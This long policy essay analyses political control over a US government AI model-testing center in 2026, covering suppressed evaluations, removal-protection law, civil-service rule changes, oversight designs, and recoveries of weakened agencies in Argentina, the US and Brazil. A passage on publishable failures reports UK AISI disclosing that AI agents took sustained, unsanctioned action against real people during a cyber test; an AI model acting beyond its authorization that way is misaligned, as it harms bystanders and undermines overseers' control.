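In early October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar to coordinate federal work on AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that a task force under Clayton would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counted from the announcement, the deadline falls in early February 2027. The June order had already given the NSA the leading role in benchmarking. Clayton's appointment put another intelligence official above the center, though it did not change the center's legal position.

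The plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House became public a week later. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The argument is reasonable given the events of June.

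Lutnick also seems to have given up some control of the center voluntarily. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with him six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running the center when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

The Associated Press's November account of the informal reporting line to a White House office relied on two former government officials. This may be the same change that The Information described, as seen by different people, so treating the two reports as separate steps toward White House control could count one change twice. An informal arrangement may also leave no document showing who gave an instruction. If a White House official asks a tester by telephone to soften a conclusion, an inspector or a congressional committee may later find no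 record of the request.

### Security, politics or a turf fight

About half of these events rest mainly on anonymous accounts.

| Event in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Web page removed, May | Reuters checked the site |
| Executive Order 14409, June | Published text |
| Instruction to stop publishing, June | Unnamed sources |
| Little influence on the Mythos and Fable decision, June | Transformer's reconstruction, partly from other outlets' reporting |
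| Framework kept private, August | Unnamed sources, but the text was still missing in September |
| Intelligence director named AI czar, October | Public appointment |
| Plan to move three officials, October | An unnamed White House official |
| Informal reporting line, November | Two unnamed former officials |

The administration's defenders can point out that some test results are dangerous to publish. The Associated Press compared the center with the federal highway safety agency, which publishes its crash tests. Crash test results don't help anyone cause a crash, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. The government may also learn more if companies trust it with unreleased models, and the order requires it to protect their confidential information. In their policy summary of the order, House Republicans similarly argued that an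 "early look" at powerful models would make the government more aware of security risks.

Some people told the Associated Press that being close to the president could also bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The administration had already asked Congress to more than double the center's budget. In October the center worked with the NSA and CISA to write a guide for AI companies, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), so the lead agencies under the June order had not excluded it.

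But danger to the public explains only part of the pattern. The center and its British partner published their warning about Kimi K3's hacking skills on July 23, four days before the date by which Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model. If officials were willing to publish that warning, it is hard to see why a similar summary about a closed American model, which its developer can monitor and switch off, would be too dangerous. Company confidentiality explains the difference better, at least for models that are not yet on sale.

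The more worrying interpretation is that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit politics or the industry. The removed web page and the private framework fit this somewhat, as does a publication record that is much harder on Chinese companies than on American ones. But no account describes an altered finding, and the critics quoted in November were talking about what might happen. Protecting the industry also doesn't fit well with the White House's actions in June, when it shut down one leading company's model and delayed another's. Hostility to Anthropic could explain the first action but not the second. ABC News noted that OpenAI, one of the companies that would supposedly benefit from a weak tester, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

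A struggle over authority explains much of the secrecy without either motive. The Journal described a fight inside the White House over who would review models, and saw the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross. Officials who have just won control of a subject often don't want another office speaking about it in public. On this account, the secrecy was a by-product and might end once everyone's role is settled. It has now lasted about six months, which is long for a "pause".

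### What outsiders lose when evaluations are secret

The most obvious loss is outsiders' ability to check the results. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long, and its appendices describe the benchmarks, test setup and statistical method (CAISI, 2026). CAISI also drew on the developer's published scores, which readers can compare with CAISI's.

Even a short report lets readers check some of its conclusions. According to NIST, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A reader who sees the counts can tell that the test supports "clearly less reliable" much better than "about a tenth as likely to succeed", but an official who receives only the sentence "K3 performs significantly below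 the frontier" cannot.

Publication also gives everyone the same baseline. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. A bank deciding whether to use the Chinese model, a foreign government and a member of Congress can all use that comparison, because it names an American model with a known release date. The K3 report is less useful as a baseline because it averages the results of the best American models without naming them. If the average on some test rose from 28 steps to 30 over six months, readers could not tell whether American models had improved or the center had dropped a weaker one from the group.

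*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the foreign policy think tank CEPA, says that many foreign governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. Britain's institute published an evaluation of Mythos within a week and warned that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. If Washington says nothing, other countries will probably rely on British findings, including those about American models.

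Congress loses an early warning when a center's reports become secret. If a center that once published a long report on each major model began publishing short ones, late and on fewer subjects, a committee could see that something was wrong without access to any secrets. The decline of the shrinking unit of 30 specialists described earlier would become visible this way within a year or so. If all of its reports were secret, it could shrink to 13 people and look the same from outside. Members would have to know what to ask for, and Budd seems to have learned even of the instruction to stop publishing from a newspaper. Congress as a body began asking about it only in August, two months later. Meanwhile, members were considering whether to establish the center in law and how much to fund it.

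### What a government can still publish

Only part of a report needs to be secret. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models, with nearly 50 pages of public findings and recommendations and a separate classified annex. Readers can disagree with the public argument while knowing that further evidence exists. The center could do the same for American models by publishing its overall judgment, the number of attempts and the main uncertainties, and withholding the prompts and attack steps.

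Delaying publication works when a finding is dangerous only for a time. Security researchers commonly give a company some months to repair a flaw before they describe it. With the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 restriction, much of the reason for withholding a general account was gone once Anthropic had dealt with the problem and the model was back in use on July 1. Delay works less well for a weakness that nobody can repair, such as a dangerous ability in a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

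When material has to stay secret, the government can give outside experts security clearances, let them read the full evaluation, and allow them to say publicly whether the summary is fair. But the officials under review would normally choose the reviewers and could dismiss them, as happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Reviewers appointed by Congress would be harder to remove. They would also need enough technical skill to notice a missing test, which is more difficult than spotting a false sentence.

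Methods can nearly always be public. The center's November draft on measuring uplift lets university groups run comparable tests on any released model, even if the center never publishes its own scores. Failures can be made public too. The October guide asks AI companies to share information publicly after their agents act without authorization. UK AISI did this itself when it disclosed that, during one of its own cyber tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

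All of these methods can mislead if officials choose case by case what to release. An office that summarizes only the evaluations in which American models did well would look open while hiding the poor results. A public log of every completed evaluation would reduce this problem. It could give each evaluation's date, its general subject and whether a summary exists, and name the model once it is on sale. This would give an attacker almost no useful information. It would also help distinguish between the competing explanations for the events of 2026, because an administration worried only about dangerous details would have little reason to refuse to publish the log.

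## Which legal protections hold and which do not

The testing center has no founding statute, so no law requires it to publish a log of its evaluations or keep a minimum number of testers, and none sets how its director is chosen. More laws govern other agencies. Members of independent commissions had legal protection against dismissal until June 2026, when the Supreme Court removed most of it. Career employees still have some protection, but the Trump administration has taken it away from about 8,000 of them, and lawsuits over that decision are under way.

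### Agency heads

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the last two Democrats on the FTC. He claimed none of the causes that the law required for their removal, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ruled for her under *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit on removing FTC commissioners. The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

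Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. Roberts reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone, so the officials who help are using the president's power and must answer to the president. He argued that they answer to the president only if the president can fire them. He relied on a 1789 debate in which the First Congress accepted that presidents could remove department heads, and on *Myers*, a 1926 case about a fired postmaster. In 1935 the Court had avoided *Myers* by calling the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that have run into the billions, and that all of this is executive work.

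Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution does not mention limits on removal and leaves them to Congress and the president, who have created commissions with protected members since 1887. In her view, the FTC's character had not changed much since 1935, when it could already investigate companies, write rules and bring cases. If Congress had since given it too much power, she argued, the Court could have struck down the extra powers and kept the protection. She also repeated the 1935 decision's point that nobody can count on officials to resist a president who may dismiss them at any time.

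Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but pointed out that presidents now also control the independent agencies' broad powers to make rules and decide disputes. Congress may have granted those powers because it expected no president to control them.

The FTC keeps its statute and its powers, so it can still investigate an AI company for deceiving its customers. But the president can now fire any commissioner who supports an investigation he dislikes. The limit on party membership has also lost most of its effect, because a president can leave empty the seats that his own party may not hold. Trump has left the Democrats' seats vacant, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), an NPR story. The decision changed little for the testing center or CISA, whose heads never had this protection from removal.

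On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried in August 2025 to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denied. The Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that keeps her in office while her lawsuit continues. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), reads the ruling as confirming that the Constitution allows protection for the Fed's governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses that the ruling was narrow. The majority held that the law probably entitled Cook to notice and a chance to respond, which leaves Trump free to try again with a better procedure.

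An AI oversight body could hardly claim the Fed's exception, which depends on a tradition going back to the First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791. Another passage in *Slaughter* is more useful to such a body. Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power and cited an older case that contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can simply help Congress legislate. He added that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions."

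An office that tested models and reported to Congress, without regulating anyone, would fit that description far better than the FTC does. The president could not fire its director or tell it what to publish. But it would depend on the executive branch for classified information, on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and on Congress for funding every year.

Congress might instead try to protect the director of the existing center. Before *Slaughter*, the Court recognized a separate exception for some lower-ranking officers, and a director who reports to the head of NIST might qualify. The exception may not last, though. *A President Unbound*, a critical article in the California Law Review, argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled cases besides the one it named.

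### Career staff

Most people who test models for the government are employees, not officers, so a different body of law covers them. A career employee who has finished probation normally gets notice before being dismissed and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An agency that fires such a tester for reporting an unwelcome result therefore has to defend the decision to an outside body.

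In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), that removes these rights from career jobs it considers "policy-influencing". The rule puts these jobs in a category called Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies must still fill them on a nonpartisan basis, but can dismiss the people in them at will. According to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*, an independent office used to investigate these employees' whistleblowing complaints, but their own agency now does.

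Agencies had proposed about 50,000 positions for the new category (Bravender, 2026, *Trump rule aims to ease firings of feds who ‘thwart’ him*). On June 3, 2026, Trump moved about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions into it. The Commerce Department was among the five departments with the most positions on the 229-page list, according to *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026), which gives no separate figure for NIST. Some of the jobs were scientific, including epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the list did not explain what policy work those jobs involved.

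According to the personnel office, 97% of the positions in the new category are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale. A junior tester is therefore unlikely to be in the category so far, but a senior scientist who approves reports could be. Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior jobs because they are the easiest to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins.

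The personnel office says the rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination (McKenzie, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, 2026). This prohibition offers some protection, since most managers try to follow written rules. But the rule also removes the usual forum where an employee could prove they were fired for political reasons.

The administration also designed the rule to be hard to challenge. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court struck down a job reclassification because the personnel office had not justified it properly. Under the new rule, the president makes the designations himself, and courts do not treat the president as an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that opponents may therefore be unable to argue that the choice of positions was arbitrary. They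 can still argue that it exceeds the president's authority or deprives employees of due process.

Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in one of the lawsuits three weeks after the order, argues that Congress meant the exemption for political appointees, not career staff. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* lists the case as ongoing. Bednar thinks the challengers may persuade the lower courts but will find the Supreme Court more hostile.

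The administration has also fired some career employees without using the new category, claiming that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, lets it ignore the civil service statutes. District judges have been skeptical. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman found that such firings violate both the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In early December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). A more important ruling should come from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most civil service cases. Wagner reported in June that all of its judges would hear a challenge together (2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

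Even employees who keep their appeal rights have to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now fire. A federal appeals court allowed this in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case the day after *Slaughter*, as DLA Piper notes. A president who wanted to stop most appeals could leave the board without enough members to decide them.

### Why courts rarely protect capacity

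The protections above belong to individuals. Freeman and Jacobs found in *Structural Deregulation* that the law protects an agency's ability to do its work even less. Besides the gap in the Administrative Procedure Act for personnel and internal organization, they examined the Constitution and several statutes that might have helped.

The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", which may include keeping agencies able to execute them. But it is unclear whether a court could enforce this duty. Congress has passed laws to protect civil servants, limit the use of acting officials and stop presidents from withholding money. Freeman and Jacobs concluded that presidents can work around all three. Open-government laws make agencies disclose some of what they do, but the exemptions are broad.

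A lawsuit usually requires a breach of a legal duty and a person whom the breach harmed. Suppose a testing office evaluated twenty models last year and only five this year because its best people left. A judge would have nothing to order, because no statute sets the number of evaluations and nobody can show that the missing fifteen would have prevented a particular accident.

Courts have still provided some protection since 2025. In October 2026 a judge blocked the Agriculture Department from moving about 2,600 employees or closing their offices while a lawsuit proceeds (Heckman 2026, *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*). The department ruined two offices by relocating them in Trump's first term, so an order like this can save a good deal of expertise.

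Courts offer much weaker relief once the damage has occurred. In September 2025, about seven months after the mass firing of recent hires began, Judge William Alsup ruled against it but did not order reinstatement. He found that the personnel office had used a power that Congress gave to each agency separately (Bloomberg Government, *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules*, 2025). A year later, another judge stopped agencies from asking job applicants to write about their favorite executive order, but found he could not stop them from considering answers they already had (Wagner, *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications*, 2026).

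Lawsuits therefore seem to work best against a large, announced plan that has not yet taken effect. They are poorly suited to protecting the testing center, because if six discouraged staff members resign over a year, there is no plan to block. Freeman and Jacobs thought Congress was the best hope, though they expected any reform to face serious political obstacles.

### The democratic argument for presidential control

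Voters elect the president but not the head of a testing office. If overcautious experts held up a useful medical model for a year, the public would need somebody to blame, and Roberts argued that putting one president in charge gives them that person. When power is spread among officials whom nobody elected and nobody can fire, each can blame the others.

Independent agencies are still subject to politics. Roberts quoted Elena Kagan, who observed before she joined the Court that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. Gorsuch discussed William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case that established a protection for neutral experts. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had been investigating, and party loyalty seems to have mattered more to his appointment than expertise.

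The Office of Personnel Management makes a similar argument about ordinary staff, saying that presidents have to delegate work under hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions to career officials they cannot supervise closely. It also notes that the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with hiring by examination, left employees removable at will. For about the first sixty years, they could not appeal a dismissal. This is a fair reply to the claim that at-will employment must bring patronage back. About 94% of the 40,500 public comments on the rule opposed it, but commenters are not a representative sample of voters.

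Unaccountable experts are a real danger in AI. Many evaluators come from a few companies and may share assumptions about which risks matter. Someone also has to decide how dangerous a model must be before the government restricts it, which means judging how much risk the public should accept.

Noll's reply, that Congress has a democratic mandate too, works for the FTC Act and the civil service laws but not for the testing center, which has no statute. Freeman and Jacobs make an argument that also applies to the center. A president can restore a rule that a predecessor repealed, but needs years to rebuild a team of experts that a predecessor drove away. Rebuilding took 14 years in the earlier example of a shrinking unit, longer than three presidential terms, so voters who wanted stronger AI testing could win an election and still not get it.

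Testing also differs from policy because much of it is fact-finding. Suppose evaluators run a simulated attack on a company network ten times and the model succeeds three times. An elected president should be able to decide whether that result justifies restricting the model, and to tell the office to study network attacks before biological weapons. But winning an election does not justify changing the reported number of successes from three to one.

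The boundary isn't exact, because evaluators choose how much time and which tools to give a model, and a different choice might have produced five successes. Political appointees could reasonably question such choices before a test, but if they object afterward, they should have to publish their objection alongside the result.

On this view, the democratic case justifies control over priorities, thresholds and responses, but not over findings. The administration's own defense of the new job category is compatible with this. Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, told reporters that employees may disagree with a president's priorities but may not thwart them, and a tester who accurately reports a bad result has not thwarted them. But an at-will employee who is fired after reporting a bad result has no good way to show that the result was the reason.

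### Designs that might last

Proposals for a more durable oversight system would stop different methods of weakening it. The table assumes that each proposal works as its supporters intend.

| Design | Cutting staff or money | Changing the task | Replacing leaders | Blocking publication | Moving decisions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Little effect | Stops it for tasks the law lists | Little effect | Only if the law requires publication | Only if the law requires consultation |
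| Multi-year money | Partly stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| New home for the center | Depends on the new department | Little effect | No effect | Could make it easier | Partly stops it |
| Licensed private auditors | Mostly stops it | Partly stops it | Mostly stops it | Only if auditors must publish | Little effect |
| State laws | Outside federal reach | Outside federal reach | Outside federal reach | Stops it for reports the law makes public | No effect |

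The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved in June 2026, would write the center's current role into law. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The statute would prevent a president from abolishing the center or removing its listed tasks by executive decision, but a president could still deprive it of staff and money, as CISA's losses in 2025 show.

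A statute's value would depend mostly on its details. Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation by a certain date, and require officials to consider the results before they restrict a model. It could also require Senate confirmation of the director, which would bring the post under the time limits on acting officials. But confirmation can take a long time, as CISA's nearly two years without a confirmed director show.

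**Multi-year funding.** The bill authorizes $20 million a year, but Congress has to pass a separate law to provide the money. Transformer reported that a House rule kept members from raising the sum further. If Congress provided several years' money at once, the center could offer a scientist a three-year project without worrying about next year's budget. A president might still refuse to spend the money. An agency head can have much the same effect by requesting no money, as Mick Mulvaney did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

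The bill would order a study of moving the center out of NIST. Transformer reported that some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, State or War. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The 2025 hiring freeze exempted national security jobs, so a center in a national security department might have escaped it. The department's secretary might also have more say in decisions about dangerous models. But the president can fire any of these secretaries, and a center in a defense or intelligence agency would probably publish less.

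**Licensed private auditors.** The Great American AI Act, which its sponsors had circulated only as a draft by summer 2026, would have the center license independent organizations to audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. A federal hiring freeze does not apply to a private auditor, and the president cannot fire its director. Several organizations would also hold the expertise, so a purge in Washington could not eliminate all of it.

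Auditor licensing is the weak point, because a hostile administration could revoke a strict auditor's license or grant one to a lenient auditor, and a center that had lost its expert staff could not tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Developers would also prefer lenient auditors if they could choose and pay their own. A statute could reduce both problems by requiring published reasons for each licensing decision and having the center assign auditors to developers.

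**State laws.** California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It protects employees who warn about such risks and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

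A president cannot dismiss the state officials who receive these reports or cut their pay. Developers also have a legal duty to disclose information to the states, but not to the federal center. However, neither California nor New York runs its own tests of frontier models, and neither has the classified knowledge that some tests require. A state can learn that a model caused an accident more easily than it can discover beforehand that the model is dangerous. State law protects against federal neglect, but governors and legislatures can still weaken their own states' offices.

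The federal government's main option against state laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. The order could not repeal a state law by itself. The administration still needs a court victory or an act of Congress, so opponents get notice and a chance to fight, which they seldom get when an office quietly loses its staff.

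The draft Great American AI Act combined preemption with $100 million for the center. Transformer reported that most Democrats found the preemption too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress, although its sponsors were trying to pass some of its provisions separately. The combination appeals to developers because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But if Congress enacts it, AI oversight would depend more on a center whose leaders the president can replace. Congress could reduce that risk by letting states keep their reporting and whistleblower rules until the federal center has its own power to require reports.

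## How fast other technical bodies declined and how they recovered

AI oversight bodies are too new to show how long one takes to recover after a government weakens it, so the best evidence comes from older technical agencies. Argentina's government took control of its statistics institute in 2007. The US Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in 2019, and in the same year a new Brazilian government began to undermine enforcement of forest law. All three countries later changed governments, and auditors or researchers measured what happened to the agencies' work.

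These cases are well documented partly because they went badly. They can show how fast a technical agency declines once a government acts against it, but not how often governments do so.

### Argentina's inflation figures

In early 2007 Néstor Kirchner's government removed the head of the consumer price index at INDEC, Argentina's national statistics institute, and then other senior professionals. Official inflation soon looked suspiciously low. The government had a financial motive, because payments on bonds it had issued rose with the index. INDEC kept publishing every month, so counting its publications alone would not have revealed a problem.

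Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, measured the distortion in Argentina's official inflation figures using prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online prices gave roughly the same inflation as the official figures. In Argentina, they gave inflation nearly three times the official rate.

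The other four countries served as a check on the method. If supermarket websites misrepresented inflation, a similar gap should have appeared in Brazil or Chile. The match in Venezuela is notable because Hugo Chávez was then removing limits on his power more aggressively than Argentina's leaders were. Some years later, though, Venezuela's central bank stopped publishing regular inflation figures.

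An error of this size compounds quickly. If prices rise by 24% a year while the official rate is 8%, goods that cost 100 pesos will cost about 236 after four years, but the official index will imply 136. Private economists noticed the gap, and in 2011 the government began fining firms that published their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then published an average of the private figures.

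Foreign pressure achieved little at first. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must supply it with accurate data, and in September 2012 the IMF (2012) regretted Argentina's lack of progress in correcting its figures for inflation and national output. The IMF censured the country in 2013. Argentina introduced a new price index the next year, but MercoPress (2015) reported that the IMF's board still found the country short of full compliance in June 2015 and gave it another year. Argentina was not borrowing from the IMF at the time, so the censure did it little harm.

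INDEC had published bad figures for almost nine years, but the repair took only about eleven months once the government changed. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. INDEC suspended the discredited index that month and began publishing a new one in June 2016. In August the IMF (2016) praised the authorities' "extraordinary efforts", and on November 9 it lifted the censure (IMF, *Press Release No. 16/497*, 2016).

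INDEC could recover this quickly partly because its former experts were still available. Graciela Bevacqua, the index chief whom Kirchner's government had removed, returned as technical director. She left again within about two months after a dispute over how long the new index would take, because even a friendly government was impatient for results.

Some of the damage was permanent, because nobody could collect the missing prices later. *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016) therefore combines the official index up to 2007 with online prices for the years after. INDEC's independence came into question again in February 2026, when its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. Hours later, President Javier Milei's government shelved a planned new method for measuring inflation, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). The government denied interfering.

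### Two research agencies in Kansas City

The Economic Research Service (ERS) studies farm markets, food and the rural economy. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year, much of it for agricultural research. In June 2019 the Agriculture Department announced that most of the two agencies' jobs would move to the Kansas City area by September 30. The department expected the move to help with recruitment, bring the agencies closer to farmers and save more than $300 million over 15 years. The Government Accountability Office later found that the decision was not fully consistent with an evidence-based approach.

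Many employees refused to relocate. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) tracked permanent full-time staff on September 30, the end of each fiscal year, and counted people with more than two years at the agency separately from newer staff.

| End of fiscal year | ERS, all staff | ERS, over two years | NIFA, all staff | NIFA, over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 229 | 288 | 236 |
| 2019 | 210 | 177 | 197 | 165 |
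| 2020 | 193 | 88 | 183 | 56 |
| 2021 | 246 | 83 | 246 | 51 |

Staffing was lowest in July 2020, when each agency had about 150 people, a low that the year-end totals don't show. By the end of fiscal 2021, ERS had 90% of its earlier headcount but only 36% as many experienced staff as before. For NIFA, the figures were 85% and 22%. By June 2022 both agencies had more people than before the move.

The agencies regained staff much faster than the hypothetical testing unit described earlier because they hired on a larger scale. ERS hired 9 people in fiscal 2018 and 71 in fiscal 2020, while NIFA's hires rose from 10 to 108. Much of this hiring happened under the administration that had ordered the move and still wanted the agencies to function. It later helped that the agencies stopped expecting everyone to be in Kansas City, and NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August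 2021 and May 2022.

Output fell along with staff. ERS published half as many research reports and journal articles in fiscal 2020 as in 2018, according to Government Executive (2023). NIFA's median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. NIFA had lost seven of its eight budget staff. By March 31, 2020, it had not made a first payment on any of that year's capacity grants, which support universities and their partners. In earlier years, at least a third of these grants had received a first payment by that date. The pandemic had only just begun, so it can explain little of the delay.

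Throughout this period, ERS still produced its usual number of outlook reports, which forecast conditions in farm markets, because a statute requires them and managers gave them priority. A legal duty to publish can apparently protect a particular product even when an agency loses half its staff, though other work may suffer.

By fiscal 2021, ERS was again issuing about as many research reports as before the move, and NIFA was processing competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years. GAO did not assess whether the newly arrived economists wrote reports as good as those of the people they replaced. The Black share of NIFA's staff had fallen from 47% to 19%.

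An agency can fill vacant positions faster than it can replace lost experience. A new employee at NIFA needs three or four years to learn to run a grant program alone, a union official told a court in 2026. The official added that many 2020 hires were "just beginning to hit their stride", according to Government Executive's *USDA hasn’t looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (2026). The union was fighting a new relocation and had a reason to stress the harm, but its estimate is consistent with GAO's figures.

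In April 2026 the department ordered more ERS and NIFA employees to move to Kansas City. AFGE Local 3403 (2026), the union for the agencies' researchers, said 76% of those affected did not intend to go. The department's lawyers expected fewer resignations than in 2019 because jobs were harder to find. The October court order blocking the department's wider relocation plans has, for now, prevented a second mass departure from these agencies.

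That order depended partly on the fiscal 2026 spending law, which barred the department from reorganizing without the approval of the House and Senate appropriations committees. Heckman (2026) reported in *Judge extends temporary pause in USDA relocations as he considers indefinite freeze* that the judge considered this provision significant. The judge halted the plans until at least December 11, when the current budget runs out, according to SEJ's *USDA Scientists Get Reprieve From Lab Closures, But For How Long?* (2026). Congress could protect an AI testing office with a similar provision, but the protection would expire with the spending law.

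### Brazil's forest monitors and inspectors

Brazil divides the protection of the Amazon between an agency that measures deforestation and one that punishes it. The space institute, INPE, runs two satellite systems. Deter sends quick alerts to inspectors, and Prodes produces the official annual rate from more detailed analysis, as IPAM's *Decline in Alerts Paves the Way for Zero Deforestation in the Amazon* explains. Ibama, the environmental enforcement agency, sends inspectors into the forest, issues fines and bans the use of illegally cleared land.

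Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019 and attacked both agencies, with very different results. In August 2019 his government dismissed INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, who had publicly defended data showing a rise in deforestation. But INPE kept measuring, and its Prodes system recorded an increase in clearing from about 7,500 square kilometers in the year to July 2018 to about 13,000 in the year to July 2021. The government held back the 2021 figure until after that year's UN climate conference, although INPE's report carried an earlier date.

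Ibama declined more, though over half of its loss of inspectors came before 2016. It had 1,311 field inspectors in 2010, 965 in 2016 and 691 in 2020. After 2019 the government also made the remaining inspectors less effective. A decree added a conciliation hearing before offenders had to pay, and Human Rights Watch (2020) found that this had in effect suspended fines for illegal logging in the Amazon since October 2019. Reuters (2021) reported that Ibama issued 11,914 fines across Brazil in 2019 and 9,516 in 2020. Mongabay's *Government inaction sees 98% of deforestation alerts go unpunished in Brazil* (2022) also reported budget cuts of 9.8% in 2020 and a further 27.4% in 2021.

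However, total annual spending on enforcement in the Amazon more than tripled in 2019 and 2020 because the government sent in the armed forces. Fines for forest offenses in the region fell to about 2,600 a year over the same period, from an average of 4,600 between 2012 and 2018. The budget alone would have suggested that Brazil's enforcement capacity was improving.

*Eroding resilience of deforestation interventions* (Kuschnig, Vashold et al., 2023) tested whether fines still deterred deforestation. It compared each year's fines in 807 municipalities with the next year's forest loss, adjusting for factors such as soy prices, cattle numbers and climate. A 1% increase in fines was associated with 0.036% less forest loss from 2003 to 2015, but 0.065% more from 2016 to 2021. Fines don't make people cut down trees, so the later figure probably means that inspectors were responding to deforestation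 without preventing it.

Offenders had paid less than 0.1% of the money Ibama had demanded in fines since 2019. This figure overstates the change a little, because offenders can delay payment for years and recent fines had been outstanding for less time. Kuschnig and colleagues also warn that their method cannot rule out every other cause. Their later period begins under Michel Temer, Bolsonaro's predecessor, so their results do not isolate Bolsonaro's effect.

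Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023 and revived the government's plan against deforestation. The official rate of Amazon deforestation fell from about 11,600 square kilometers in the year to July 2022 to 9,064 in 2023 and 6,518 in 2024, according to INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025). INPE estimated 5,796 square kilometers for 2025 in *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025). The rate fell to around 3,300 in the year to July 2026, the lowest since records began in 1988, according to Ritchie's *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (2026).

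Ibama had not rebuilt its staff by then. Brasil de Fato (2025) reported that inspectors were leaving for better-paid work and that their salaries had dropped from among the ten best in government to about sixtieth. Environment minister Marina Silva had said in 2024, "You don't rebuild a country overnight." The forest recovered faster than the agency, so a larger staff cannot be the main explanation for the forest's recovery.

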